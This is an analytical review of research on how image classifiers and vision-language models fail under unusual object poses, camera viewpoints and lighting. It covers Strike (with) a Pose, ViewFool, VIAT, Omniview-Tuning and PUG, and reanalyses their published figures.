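Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, also object that laboratory recordings cover few objects. They instead searched the web for pictures of ten categories that were unusual in a single respect, such as pose or weather. Weather is the closest of their factors to lighting. (ImageNet-X similarly labels existing ImageNet pictures for factors such as pose.) A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ordinary pictures of the ten categories scored 83.9% on similar pictures, 76.1% on unusual poses, 71.5% on unusual weather and 51.4%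 when both were unusual. That last score is at least 9 points lower than predicted by adding the two losses (63.7%), multiplying the fractions of accuracy retained (64.9%) or applying the odds rule (60.5%).

These real photographs show the same pattern as the invented table in the previous section, but they are weak evidence about light. Snow and fog hide parts of an object as well as changing its illumination. Each of the four figures also comes from different photographs of different objects, so the pictures that combine an odd pose with bad weather may be harder to classify for other reasons.

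## Random poses under three brightness levels: Strike (with) a Pose

A rendering program can show a bus upside down, at any distance and under any lighting, whereas a turntable can only spin a toy bus about one axis. The program can also repeat a scene with only the lighting changed. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used rendering to test Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, on millions of random poses at three brightness levels.

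### Thirty objects and a check on realism

The team bought about 100 textured 3D models and kept the best 30, all from ImageNet categories. Twenty are vehicles, such as a school bus and a cab, and ten are other things a car might encounter, such as a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. The background was plain grey, the average colour of ImageNet photographs, so the classifier couldn't use a road or sky to identify the object.

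Unrealistic renders could cause errors that have nothing to do with pose. To check for this, the team rendered each object in 36 ordinary views, with twelve yaw angles at each of three distances. Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of these renders correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. The score for the renders is slightly inflated because the team had kept only 3D models that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence.

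The check also differs from the main experiment in more than pose. The supplement to the conference version of *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019) describes a white background, a different balance of light and a second rendering program. The 83% is therefore good evidence that the objects are recognisable, but the check is not a true reference condition for the random poses.

A second check used 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified. The team rendered each object to match its photograph. Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renders whose photographs looked unlike ImageNet's. When the photographs looked ordinary, it classified about 45% of the renders correctly, so the renders were, if anything, easier to classify than the photographs.

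### Six numbers for a pose

Three angles (yaw, pitch and roll) and three coordinates (x, y and depth z) describe a pose. The program rotates every point v of the object and then shifts it:

v′ = R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v + (x, y, z).

The random search sampled each angle uniformly from the full circle and the depth from a range 28 units long. It sampled x and y so that the object's centre stayed in the frame. The team generated a million images of each object at each brightness level, or 90 million in all.

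Random sampling measures how much of the pose space fails. To steer Inception-v3 towards a particular wrong label t, the team looked for the pose w that maximises f_t(R(w)), the probability that the classifier f gives to t for the rendered image R(w). A standard renderer can't supply the gradient of this quantity, so they estimated it by finite differences. The program moves one parameter slightly up and slightly down, renders both versions, and compares the classifier's loss L for the target label:

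∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001.

The search encodes each angle as a cosine and a sine, so that 359° and 1° count as neighbours. This gives nine parameters and requires 18 renders per step. Each search started from the best of 300 random poses and took 100 steps.

The targets were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had most often produced for each object, so they were relatively easy. The finite-difference search hit its target in a median of 92% of runs, and a random search in 78%. Both methods had 100 steps, but the random search needs only one render per step, so some of the difference may come from the finite-difference search's extra renders. A third method used a renderer that supplies gradients, but the gradients were noisy and it reached only 32%.

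### How few poses Inception-v3 recognised

Inception-v3 correctly classified a median of 3.09% of the random samples. Its accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella, with a mean of about 7% over the 30 objects. The eight objects below 1% are all vehicles closely related to other ImageNet classes, such as the minivan, the minibus and the police van, so some of the errors may only be confusions between similar vehicles. Many errors were much stranger, and the model assigned 990 of the 1,000 possible labels across the 30 objects. It gave a typical object 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7.

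The low figure reflects distance and framing as well as odd angles. The team matched its second renderer's settings to these, and in those settings the object is between 2 and 30 units from the camera. The ordinary views were at 4, 6 and 8 units. If the two scales agree, nearly four in five random samples put the object farther away than any ordinary view did. At 16 units, the middle of the range, the object covers a quarter of the area it covers at 8. Its centre could also lie at the edge of the frame, which cuts off part of the object. Correct answers were concentrated at the near end of the range.

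Balls provide a partial control. When the team ran the same search on three footballs, Inception-v3 was wrong only 4% to 5% of the time, so small size and awkward placement do not cause high error on every object. It was wrong 47% of the time on a volleyball and 48% on a ping-pong ball, though its wrong labels were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". A ball's outline stays the same when it turns, and so does its shading under a fixed lamp, so the low error on footballs doesn't show whether new outlines or new shading caused the failures on other objects.

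### One parameter at a time

Alcorn and colleagues also measured how far a recognised pose could change before Inception-v3 failed. For each object, they took 100 random poses that the model had classified correctly and replaced one parameter with 100 random values while holding the other five constant. The last column below follows from the geometry of the lamp and is not from the paper.

| Parameter | Median failure rate | Typical smallest change that caused an error | Shading of a matt surface |
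|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels | constant |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels | constant |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image | constant |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° | constant |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° | changes |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° | changes |

The lamp's rays are parallel, so shifting the object doesn't change the angle at which they meet its surface. The rays also point straight down, along the yaw axis, so yaw doesn't change that angle either. For a matt object, yaw has the same effect as moving the camera around it. The 69% is therefore evidence that a new view can cause errors even when the shading doesn't change.

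Pitching or rolling an object changes both the view and the shading. The higher failure rates for these rotations could come from the shading, or from exposing roofs and undersides, which people seldom photograph. For a selection of failed poses, the team searched ImageNet's roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same category and found no similar pictures, which favours the second explanation. ViewFool, a later search method, avoids this confound by moving the camera instead of the object.

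The 8° to 10° figures give the smallest harmful change among 100 random draws, so many other changes of the same size may have done no harm. The starting poses were also random rather than upright, and some were probably already close to poses that Inception-v3 fails to recognise.

### Transfer and retraining

"Strike (with) a Pose" tested whether other networks fail on the same poses as Inception-v3, using 1,350 images per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%. These rates are less striking given that AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of unselected random poses.

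The wrong labels are better evidence of a shared weakness. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%, against about 0.1% expected by chance. YOLOv3, which also locates objects and was trained on a different set of photographs, was tested on 13 of the objects. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but on only 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had recognised.

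Alcorn and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which adds misclassified images to the training data. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet plus 30 new categories, one for each object's misclassified images. They held out seven other objects of the same kinds as seven of the 30.

| Median error on random poses | Original AlexNet | Retrained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
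| 7 held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

The 6.7% is weak evidence that the network learned to handle pose. As the team points out, the network could have used the grey background to tell the 30 new categories from ImageNet's thousand, and then told the objects apart by features unrelated to shape, such as colour. It would then be choosing among only 30 labels, and guessing would be right 3.3% of the time. On held-out objects the retrained network was right 10.8% of the time, which is better than guessing but far from a general solution. The team suspected that many more 3D objects would help but had no suitable collection to test this.

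### What the three lights changed

All the other pose experiments used the medium light. For the random samples, the team also used a bright and a dark setting. In each, a white lamp pointed straight down and white ambient light reached every surface equally. Renderers usually add the ambient light to the matt formula:

pixel value = reflectance × (ambient + directional × cos θ),

with the cosine again zero on surfaces that face away. If this renderer did the same, the settings multiplied the reflectance as follows:

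| Setting | Directional | Ambient | Multiplier, surface facing up | Multiplier, surface facing sideways or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Dark | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The dark setting uses exactly half the light of the medium one. This dims the whole object evenly, except where the medium light clips values, and changes its contrast with the grey background. The bright setting overexposes the object, clipping upward-facing surfaces in any colour channel where they reflect more than about 36% of the light, and vertical surfaces where they reflect more than about 63%. The experiment did not vary the colour or direction of the light.

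The strong ambient light also kept shading mild. Under the medium setting, a surface facing the lamp is only 1.4 times as bright as the same material facing away. Shading is therefore less likely to explain most of the pitch and roll failures, and the lighting test had little shading to vary.

### A small difference near the floor

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues computed the accuracy under each light and took the largest difference between any two. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points. They concluded that accuracy is low under all three lights and that changing the lighting would not remove the vulnerability to pose. Their data support this. Inception-v3 recognises a typical object in 3% of poses overall, so its accuracy on that object can't be high under any of the three lights.

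The median difference of 2.29 points between the best and worst light is large relative to the median accuracy of 3.09%. An object at both medians might have accuracies of 4.2%, 3.1% and 1.9% under the three lights. Whatever the middle value, the best light must yield between 2 and 2.5 times as many correct answers as the worst. Sampling noise can't explain this, because with a million images per light the standard error is about 0.02 points. Because of the floor effect, a bad light could lower such a low accuracy only slightly, so the small absolute difference doesn't show that light matters little, and the team did not claim that it does.

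At least about half the poses that Inception-v3 recognised under this object's best light must therefore fail under its worst, when only brightness changes. That is of the same order as the 42% to 83% failure rates for changing a single pose parameter. On the odds scale, a fall from 4.2% to 1.9% equals a fall from 83% to about 69%. The object is hypothetical, since the two medians may come from different objects, but the calculation shows that a difference of 2.29 points can hide a large effect of brightness.

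Because the team took absolute differences, the summary also doesn't show which light was best. Overexposure might have hurt every object, or pale objects might have done better in the dark setting and black ones in the bright setting. Both patterns could produce the same median.

Alcorn and colleagues also compared the labels themselves. For each object, they listed the 50 labels that Inception-v3 gave most often under each light, and divided the number common to all three lists by the number that appeared on any of them. The median was 47.1%, or roughly 29 to 36 shared labels out of 50. Lists drawn at random from a thousand labels would hardly ever have one in common, so the object and its poses clearly constrain the errors. The team inferred that certain poses are strongly associated with certain labels regardless of lighting, but the lists pool all the poses of an object. If a bus on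 its roof changed from one label to another when the light changed, and a bus on its side changed the opposite way, the lists would stay the same. Testing the inference requires comparing the same pose under different lights.

### A reanalysis that would help

The same scenes could be used to test the effect of light. The first step would be to take the poses that Inception-v3 recognised under medium light, about 30,000 for a typical object, and render them again under the bright and dark settings. The share it still recognises would measure the effect of brightness without including poses it had already failed to recognise.

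Selecting poses this way favours the medium light, because some of them will have been borderline successes that any small disturbance would undo. To correct for this, the experiment could repeat the selection under each of the other lights. It could also turn the same poses by a small yaw, say 2°, which changes no shading, and use the number of successes lost as a baseline.

Measuring how light and pose interact requires a baseline accuracy that is neither near zero nor set to 100% by the way the images were selected. The 36 ordinary views meet this requirement, with an accuracy of 83%. Thirty objects in 36 views make 1,080 images per light, which gives a standard error of at least 1 percentage point. Rendering these views under all three lights, both upright and tilted by a moderate pitch, would complete a 3 × 2 factorial design. Testing lamps from the side or in other colours would only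 require changing the settings.

All these results describe classifiers that were in use in 2018, and newer ones do much better on unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) reports losses of 14.5 to 45.5 points across 38 networks. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right one of two labels for 97.7% of rotated objects, close to the human score of 98.9%. A current model would probably be accurate enough on random poses for a test to show the effect of lighting, though with only two labels to choose from, its accuracy might be too high for the effect to show.

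## Searching for the worst viewpoint with the light held fixed

Alcorn and colleagues rotated their objects under a lamp, so pitch and roll changed the shading along with the view. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) kept the object and its lighting fixed and moved the camera. They also searched for views that a classifier gets wrong, so their main results describe the worst case rather than the average.

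### A scene that stores its own light

The search needs pictures from thousands of camera positions that nobody knows in advance. ViewFool gets them from a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns a single scene from photographs with known camera positions. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction. It returns the colour of the light leaving the point in that direction, and a density, which is high in solid matter and near zero in air. To compute a pixel, the program samples points along the line of sight and adds up their colours:

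pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is its opacity, and Tᵢ is the share of its light that gets past the points in front. If the line meets a half-transparent point and then an opaque one, each supplies half of the pixel. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the photographs.

This network stores the light that leaves each surface, which already combines the effects of the lamps, the shadows and the material. It has no separate input for lighting, so the search cannot change the illumination. Highlights still move with the camera if the network has learned them well enough from the photographs.

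The light is constant, but it may not reach every side of the object equally. If the lamp hung overhead, a low camera sees the darker parts, which may be why some of the views are harmful. Each result also applies only to the lighting in the original photographs. The team would have had to photograph every object again to test whether a bad view stays bad under another lamp.

### What the search maximises

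A camera pose v consists of three angles and three shifts. ViewFool looks for a distribution p of harmful poses rather than a single one. It maximises

E_{v∼p}[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ·H(p), with H(p) = −E_{v∼p}[log p(v)].

R(v) is the rendered image, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. The loss L is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, so the first term favours misleading poses. H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the poses spread out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term.

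Without the entropy term, p would shrink towards the single worst pose. The yaw angles found for ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 4.6° with λ = 0 and 21.6° with λ = 0.01. The wider distribution includes some harmless views, so ResNet-50's error rate on sampled views fell from 92.0% to 88.8%. At the centre of the distribution, the error rate was 96% without the term and 98% with it.

Dong and colleagues wanted a range of harmful poses partly because a photographer can't place a real camera to the exact degree, and a pose that fools the classifier is only useful if nearby poses fool it too. A range also guards against flaws in the rendering, which might fool the classifier at one pose but are unlikely to do so across a whole region.

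The search starts from a Gaussian distribution over six numbers and uses a tanh function to map each number into its permitted range. Computing exact gradients through the renderer would take more than 300 GB of graphics memory for one 400 × 400 picture, so in each round the program draws 50 poses, renders them and records the classifier's loss on each. It then moves the mean towards the poses with high loss, and widens the distribution if poses far from the mean had the highest loss. It stops after 100 rounds, or 5,000 pictures. One object takes about four and a half hours on a single graphics card.

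The yaw can take any value, but the other two angles are limited, one to ±30° and the other to between 20° and 160°. The camera starts 4 units from the object and can shift by at most 1 unit along one axis and half a unit along each of the other two. The object therefore stays large in the picture, unlike in *Strike (with) a Pose*, where many random samples put it far away.

### A region of failure for nearly every object

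The team tested 100 textured 3D models of rigid objects, each with a NeRF trained on 100 views. ResNet-50 misclassified 54.0% of random views within the permitted range, and 98% of the objects when they were viewed from the centre of the distribution the search found. For ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the figures were 47.5% and 92%. So these networks classify about half of the permitted views correctly, but almost every object has a region of views that they misclassify.

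These percentages include errors on objects that the classifier could not recognise in the first place. ResNet-50 was already wrong on 19% of the pictures used to train the NeRFs. A strict attack rate would exclude those errors and could differ by several points.

The result also depends on how far the camera is allowed to move. With rotations only, ResNet-50's error rate was 96% over the full range, 91% over half of it and 79% over a quarter. With shifts only, from one fixed angle, the error rate was 67%.

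### Forty classifiers on the same views

Running the search separately against every classifier would be slow, so Dong and colleagues built a fixed test set. ImageNet-V contains 10,000 pictures on a white background, 100 of each object, sampled from the distributions the search found against ResNet-50. The results below are from the full set for 40 classifiers, which Dong, Ruan and colleagues published with their code. The last column is calculated from the other two and is not in their table.

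| Classifier | Natural views | ImageNet-V | Odds of a correct answer divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 60.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 23.6% | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 73.3% | 18.9% | 11.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 86.0% | 37.7% | 10.2 |
| Swin-L | 90.0% | 47.4% | 10.0 |
| MAE ViT-H | 83.7% | 49.9% | 5.2 |

No classifier reached 50% accuracy on the adversarial views. Swin-L, a large transformer, beats VGG-16 by 34 points on these views, but the odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of about ten for both. On that scale, Swin-L is no more robust to viewpoint changes; it is better at recognising objects from any side. The odds fall by a factor of only five for MAE ViT-H, which was first trained to fill in hidden patches of pictures. Its two smaller versions also did better than most on this measure, with factors of 5.6 and 7.1. All three results suggest that this kind of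 training helps, but three related networks are weak evidence.

AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training picture to make a network tolerate noise and blur, did nothing for viewpoint.

The search targeted ResNet-50 and reduced its accuracy to about 11% on samples from the same distributions, yet the table lists its accuracy as 23.6%. It would explain the gap if the two figures came from differently trained copies of the network. The views found against ResNet-50 also fooled nine other architectures on between 60% and 90% of samples, so other networks share the weakness.

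### Ruling out the renderer

A NeRF can blur fine detail or leave faint artifacts in the space around an object. ResNet-50 might be failing because of those flaws rather than the viewpoint.

Because the 100 objects began as 3D models, Dong and colleagues could render each original model from the same harmful pose, without the NeRF. ResNet-50's error rate fell from 98% to 91%, and ViT-B/16's from 92% to 88%. Without the entropy term, the rates fell more, by 9 and 14 points, which supports the argument that a wide distribution depends less on rendering flaws. But with shifts only, the entropy term did not reduce the drop, and ResNet-50's error rate fell from 67% to 46%, which suggests that rendering flaws matter most when the view itself does little harm.

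The original models are still computer graphics, so the team also tested eight real objects. They photographed each one 100 times with a phone, trained a NeRF on the photographs, ran the search, then filmed the object from around the pose the search had found. ResNet-50 was wrong on 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, including a school bus, a keyboard and a pineapple. It was never wrong about the orange, which looks much the same from every side. The 100 frames of each short video are nearly identical, so the sample is effectively eight objects. Still, NeRF artefacts can't appear in real footage, so they alone can't explain the errors on these objects.

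### Training on the worst views

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned the search into a training method called VIAT. It solves

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E_{v∼pᵢ}[L(f_W(R(v)), yᵢ)] + λ·H(pᵢ) }.

The inner maximisation is ViewFool's search for object i. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights W to lower the loss on the views this search finds. Objects often have several regions of harmful views, and a single Gaussian can cover only one, so VIAT uses a mixture of 15 Gaussians. To save time, it updates the search for only one object per category in each round of training. It also shares harmful views among objects of the same category, because the network can fail on different objects from much the same directions, as it did with four different sofas.

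The team trained on 900 rendered objects from 100 ImageNet categories and held out another 100 objects. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs of those categories and on the worst views of the held-out objects.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
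| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Much of its benefit came simply from training on more views of objects, since random views produced nearly half of the gain for ResNet-50 and about 70% of it for ViT-B/16.

The gain shrinks as the test images become less like the training objects. ResNet-50 improved by 51 points on the held-out renders, by 11 on ImageNet-V, and by only 1.4 on CO3D, a set of videos of everyday objects. On five categories of real video from another collection, the improvement ranged from half a point for shoes to 5.5 points for cameras. This must be partly because ordinary videos contain few extreme views, so there were fewer errors to correct. The network may also have learned the look of the rendered objects.

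The same paper introduces ImageNet-V+, with about 100,000 adversarial views of 1,000 objects. The VIAT-trained ViT-B/16 scored 75.5% on it, while the best of 40 other networks scored 29.4%. The comparison is hardly fair, because VIAT was built around these objects and its network had trained on most of them. An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), adds a certified radius, a distance around a camera pose within which the classifier's answer is guaranteed.

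VIAT took around 400 GPU-hours to tune one ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects, which makes it too slow for much larger models. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) therefore dropped the rendering loop for CLIP-style models. The team collected 4.6 million captioned images of roughly 100,000 objects, each shown from many viewpoints. A vision-language model wrote the captions, but the team had to tell it what each object was because it also misnamed objects seen from unusual angles.

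Omniview-Tuning keeps CLIP's usual training objective and adds a second one. For each object, it computes a central image embedding, finds the five views whose embeddings lie farthest from that centre, and pulls them towards it. To disturb the rest of the model as little as possible, the method moves only these outliers, trains under 5% of the parameters, and leaves the text network unchanged.

| Test set | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | After tuning | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | After tuning |
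|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 58.1% | 65.4% | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-V+ | 44.2% | 61.7% | 66.4% | 75.4% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 48.5% | 56.9% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| MIRO, objects from all sides | 34.6% | 42.4% | 48.1% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 69.0% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet-R, art and toys | 64.9% | 57.0% | 81.8% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 56.0% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 64.4% |

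The smaller model gained 7 to 8 points on three viewpoint sets and lost 5 to 8 points on sketches, artwork and small pictures. The biggest gain was on ImageNet-V+, but its objects were in the tuning data. Tuning looks like a poor trade for the stronger model, MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, which gained 2 points on ImageNet-V and lost nearly 2 on each of the sets that test unusual poses and all-round views. FOCAL, a later approach, leaves the model as it is and corrects the picture at test time.

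The untuned MetaCLIP scored 77.3% on ImageNet-V, compared with 49.9% for the best classifier of 2022. The two tests may have used different label lists, but larger and more varied training sets have probably improved robustness to viewpoint more than either special method has. ImageNet-V is also getting easier for a reason unrelated to robustness. It contains the worst views for ResNet-50, and a new model's worst views may be different.

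### Unusual poses without an adversary

Abbas and Deny measured the average case across 38 networks. They rendered 27,540 pictures of 17 objects, turning each object about one axis at a time, and found a mean loss of 29.5 points compared with upright poses. The best network, a large EfficientNet trained on 300 million pictures, lost 14.5 points. All the networks did worst when the object was turned by about 90° out of the image plane, which often hides its most recognizable side. Like *Strike (with) a Pose*, the study turned the object rather than moving the camera, so changes in shading may have contributed to the losses.

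They also combined rotation about all three axes with a change of size, without varying the light. For most networks, the accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under each alone. Rotation and size therefore don't interact much on a multiplicative scale, even though together they lowered a network's accuracy by as much as 78 points.

On real videos from CO3D, the mean loss was only 5.2 points compared with ordinary photographs of the same categories. People filmed these videos by walking around each object, which leaves its lighting unchanged, but they rarely filmed from below or directly above. The rendered poses are harder partly because they are less common in real life.

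Ollikka and colleagues gave people and models the same two-label test with 51 objects. Five vision networks scored 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 98.9% on the rotated objects when they had more time, but only 69.8% when the picture was visible for 40 milliseconds. With such brief viewing, people and the networks made errors on different pictures, so people under time pressure are not a good model of the networks.

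The 67.1% figure understates the networks' accuracy on random poses. Nearly half of the rotated pictures were included because an EfficientNet had failed on them, and the five networks scored 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the rest. The EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses, and weighting the two groups to match that rate gives an accuracy of roughly 76%.

Accuracy varied far more among the vision-language models, all from 2024, than among the vision networks. On rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 96.6%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. At least one model family was nearly as accurate as people on this easy version of the task.

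### Multimodal models and foundation encoders

Models do worse on poses found by adversarial search than on random ones. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, ran such a search using only one photograph per object. Their program cuts out the object, reconstructs it in 3D, turns it, and pastes it back with a generative model that also repaints the shadows. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 scored 98.0% on the original photographs, 62.6% after random changes of pose and 18.0% on the worst poses the search found. GPT-4o's accuracy at answering questions about such pictures fell from 75.4% to 56.3% with random changes and to 50.3% with changes the search had found by attacking CLIP.

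The light can vary here, and the risk of artefacts is larger than in ViewFool. The team tested for artefacts by filming 12 real objects in the harmful poses. OpenCLIP correctly classified every natural photograph of these objects, none of the generated pictures, and 51.3% of the filmed frames. The poses do reduce the model's accuracy, but the drop on filmed frames was only about half the drop on generated pictures. The rest could come from flaws in the generated pictures or from the camera operator not matching the poses exactly.

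Tests from 2025 and 2026 have mostly moved from naming objects to other tasks. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) gave seven pretrained image encoders labelled pictures of objects from one angle, then used their features to outline objects seen from up to 90° away. DINOv3, which was trained on images without labels, overlapped best with the correct outlines, scoring 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. CLIP scored 0.70, and its relative SigLIP2 scored only 0.48, although it is newer. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) also found CLIP less stable than two alternatives, especially at accidental viewpoints, where an object's alignment happens to hide its shape.

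*4MT-VLM* (2026) tests lighting and viewpoint separately. It measures whether vision-language models can recognise a place, either from the same viewpoint with the sun in a new position or from a viewpoint at least 45° away. The models generally handled the change in sunlight. When the viewpoint changed, none of the 14 open-weight models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, exceeded 31% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. At 135° the pooled accuracy of all 16 models was 15%, significantly below chance, perhaps because they were matching the scene to something like its mirror image. The viewpoint test is harder, since a model can pass the sunlight test by comparing layouts but must work out a new layout when the viewpoint changes. The results also concern places, not objects.

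Current models also do poorly on other viewpoint tasks. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model has to move a camera until it reproduces a target view. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall result of the models tested, which included GPT-5, but it succeeded in only 12% of tasks, while people succeeded in 93%. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) reports poor results for 24 multimodal models on questions about which way an object faces. A model can fail both tests and still name a mug from any side, so these scores are weak evidence about classification. The 2024 results of Ollikka and colleagues are still the closest guide to how well models name objects in unusual poses.

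The image encoders may not be the source of the problem. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) found that a simple linear readout could recover an object's rotation from CLIP and SigLIP embeddings to within 3°, even though multimodal models failed to report it. As with the lamp information in AlexNet, this doesn't show that later stages use the information.

Training pictures are another likely cause. *Every9D-22M* (2026) found that the viewpoints in ImageNet3D, a set of ImageNet photographs with labelled poses, cluster sharply around the height of the object. People photograph things from roughly level with them. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested the effect of training on many views of each scene. The task was to pick the odd one out from two views of one object and one view of another. On a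 scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, people scored 78.9 and VGGT, a network trained to work out depth and camera position from several views, scored 83.0. DINOv2-L, which supplies VGGT's input features but learned from separate pictures, scored 28.5. VGGT was not trained on the task, so the multi-view training appears to account for most of the difference, at least for matching shapes.

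## Coloured lights and crossed lighting in rendered scenes

*Strike (with) a Pose* varied the brightness of a white lamp, and ViewFool did not vary the lighting. Neither tested coloured light, which can remove all the signal from a colour channel so that rescaling cannot restore it. *PUG* (Bordes et al., 2023) tested coloured light on rendered objects, and the models scored lower when the lighting varied than when any other factor did, including pose. But this comparison is flawed because the images with coloured light also use a different scene.

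### Light as the apparent worst factor

PUG stands for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, after the Unreal Engine, the video-game software that rendered the pictures. For the part called PUG: ImageNet, Bordes and colleagues collected 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet categories and made 122 pictures of each, 88,328 in all, changing one factor at a time. For each model, 64 pictures vary the background, nine the surface texture, seven the light and six the size. The other 36 vary the rotation of either the object or the camera about one of three axes.

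The team then averaged each model's accuracy over the values of each factor. The table shows four of the models. Swin is a transformer that compares image patches within small windows.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Object yaw | Object roll | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 38.0% | 22.9% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 56.9% | 34.2% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 47.5% | 28.5% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
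| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 51.8% | 26.4% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

Twelve of the 13 models tested scored lowest on light. The exception, BLIP, scored below 1% on every factor, about the same as guessing among 151 labels, so its results give no information about the effect of light.

These figures are average accuracies, and the table has no separate column for the reference condition, so readers can't calculate how much accuracy each change loses. The yaw average includes that condition (the unturned object), but the roll average starts at 45°. Even with yaw, the mildest change in the table, ResNet-50 scores 43 points lower than on photographs. Part of that gap may come from the 3D models, which Bordes and colleagues say vary significantly in quality.

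### Seven lights in another scene

The paper's main text describes the light factor as intensity, but the appendix lists seven colours: white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. All except white are fully saturated. Red, green and blue each leave two of the three colour channels empty, and cyan, magenta and yellow each leave one empty. The light average of 13.6% therefore comes mostly from extreme colours, which few photographs in any training set contain.

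According to the appendix, the pictures that vary pose, size or texture use a scene called "SaltFlats", which the team describes as the most basic background, while those that vary the light use one called "Opera". A red-lit object in Opera therefore differs from the same object in SaltFlats in both light and surroundings, and either could cause an error.

A little algebra puts a limit on how much of the damage colour can have done. Let w be a model's accuracy under the white light in Opera and c its average accuracy under the six colours. The published figure is their weighted mean:

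light average = (w + 6c) / 7.

For CLIP ViT-L/14 the average is 4.3%, so w + 6c = 30.1%. Since c can't be negative, the model was right on at most about 30% of the white-lit objects in Opera, compared with 51.8% of the objects turned by various yaw angles in SaltFlats. A gap of more than 21 points therefore remains even under white light, nearly half of the 47.5-point difference between the two columns. Something other than colour must account for this gap. The scene is the most obvious explanation, although the white setting may also be brighter or dimmer than the usual light in SaltFlats.

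That limit assumes that CLIP got every coloured picture wrong. If it got some of them right, colour did less harm and the scene did more. For ResNet-50 the published average hardly restricts the answer at all:

| Assumed accuracy in Opera under white light | Implied average under the six colours | Implied cost of colour |
|---|---|---|
| 40.0% | 9.2% | 30.8 points |
| 30.0% | 10.9% | 19.1 points |
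| 20.0% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 13.6% | 13.6% | none |

All four rows are consistent with the published 13.6%, so coloured light might be the most harmful factor in the dataset, or objects in Opera might be hard to recognise whatever the lighting.

The repair is to compare each colour with white light in the same scene:

effect of red = accuracy (red, Opera) − accuracy (white, Opera).

A researcher can measure accuracy under each light colour without rendering new pictures, because Bordes and colleagues released theirs with a file that lists the scene and light colour of each one. The work consists of running a classifier on the 5,068 lighting pictures and averaging its accuracy by colour. With 724 objects per colour, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of 1.7 points. Because the same objects appear under every light, estimates of the differences between colours should be even more precise.

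Opera and SaltFlats are both among the 64 backgrounds, so the dataset also has pictures of every object in each scene under its default light. A researcher could compare results in SaltFlats and Opera under default light to measure the effect of the scene along with its usual lighting. Comparing default with white light in Opera would measure any difference between those two settings, and comparing white with red light there would measure the effect of colour.

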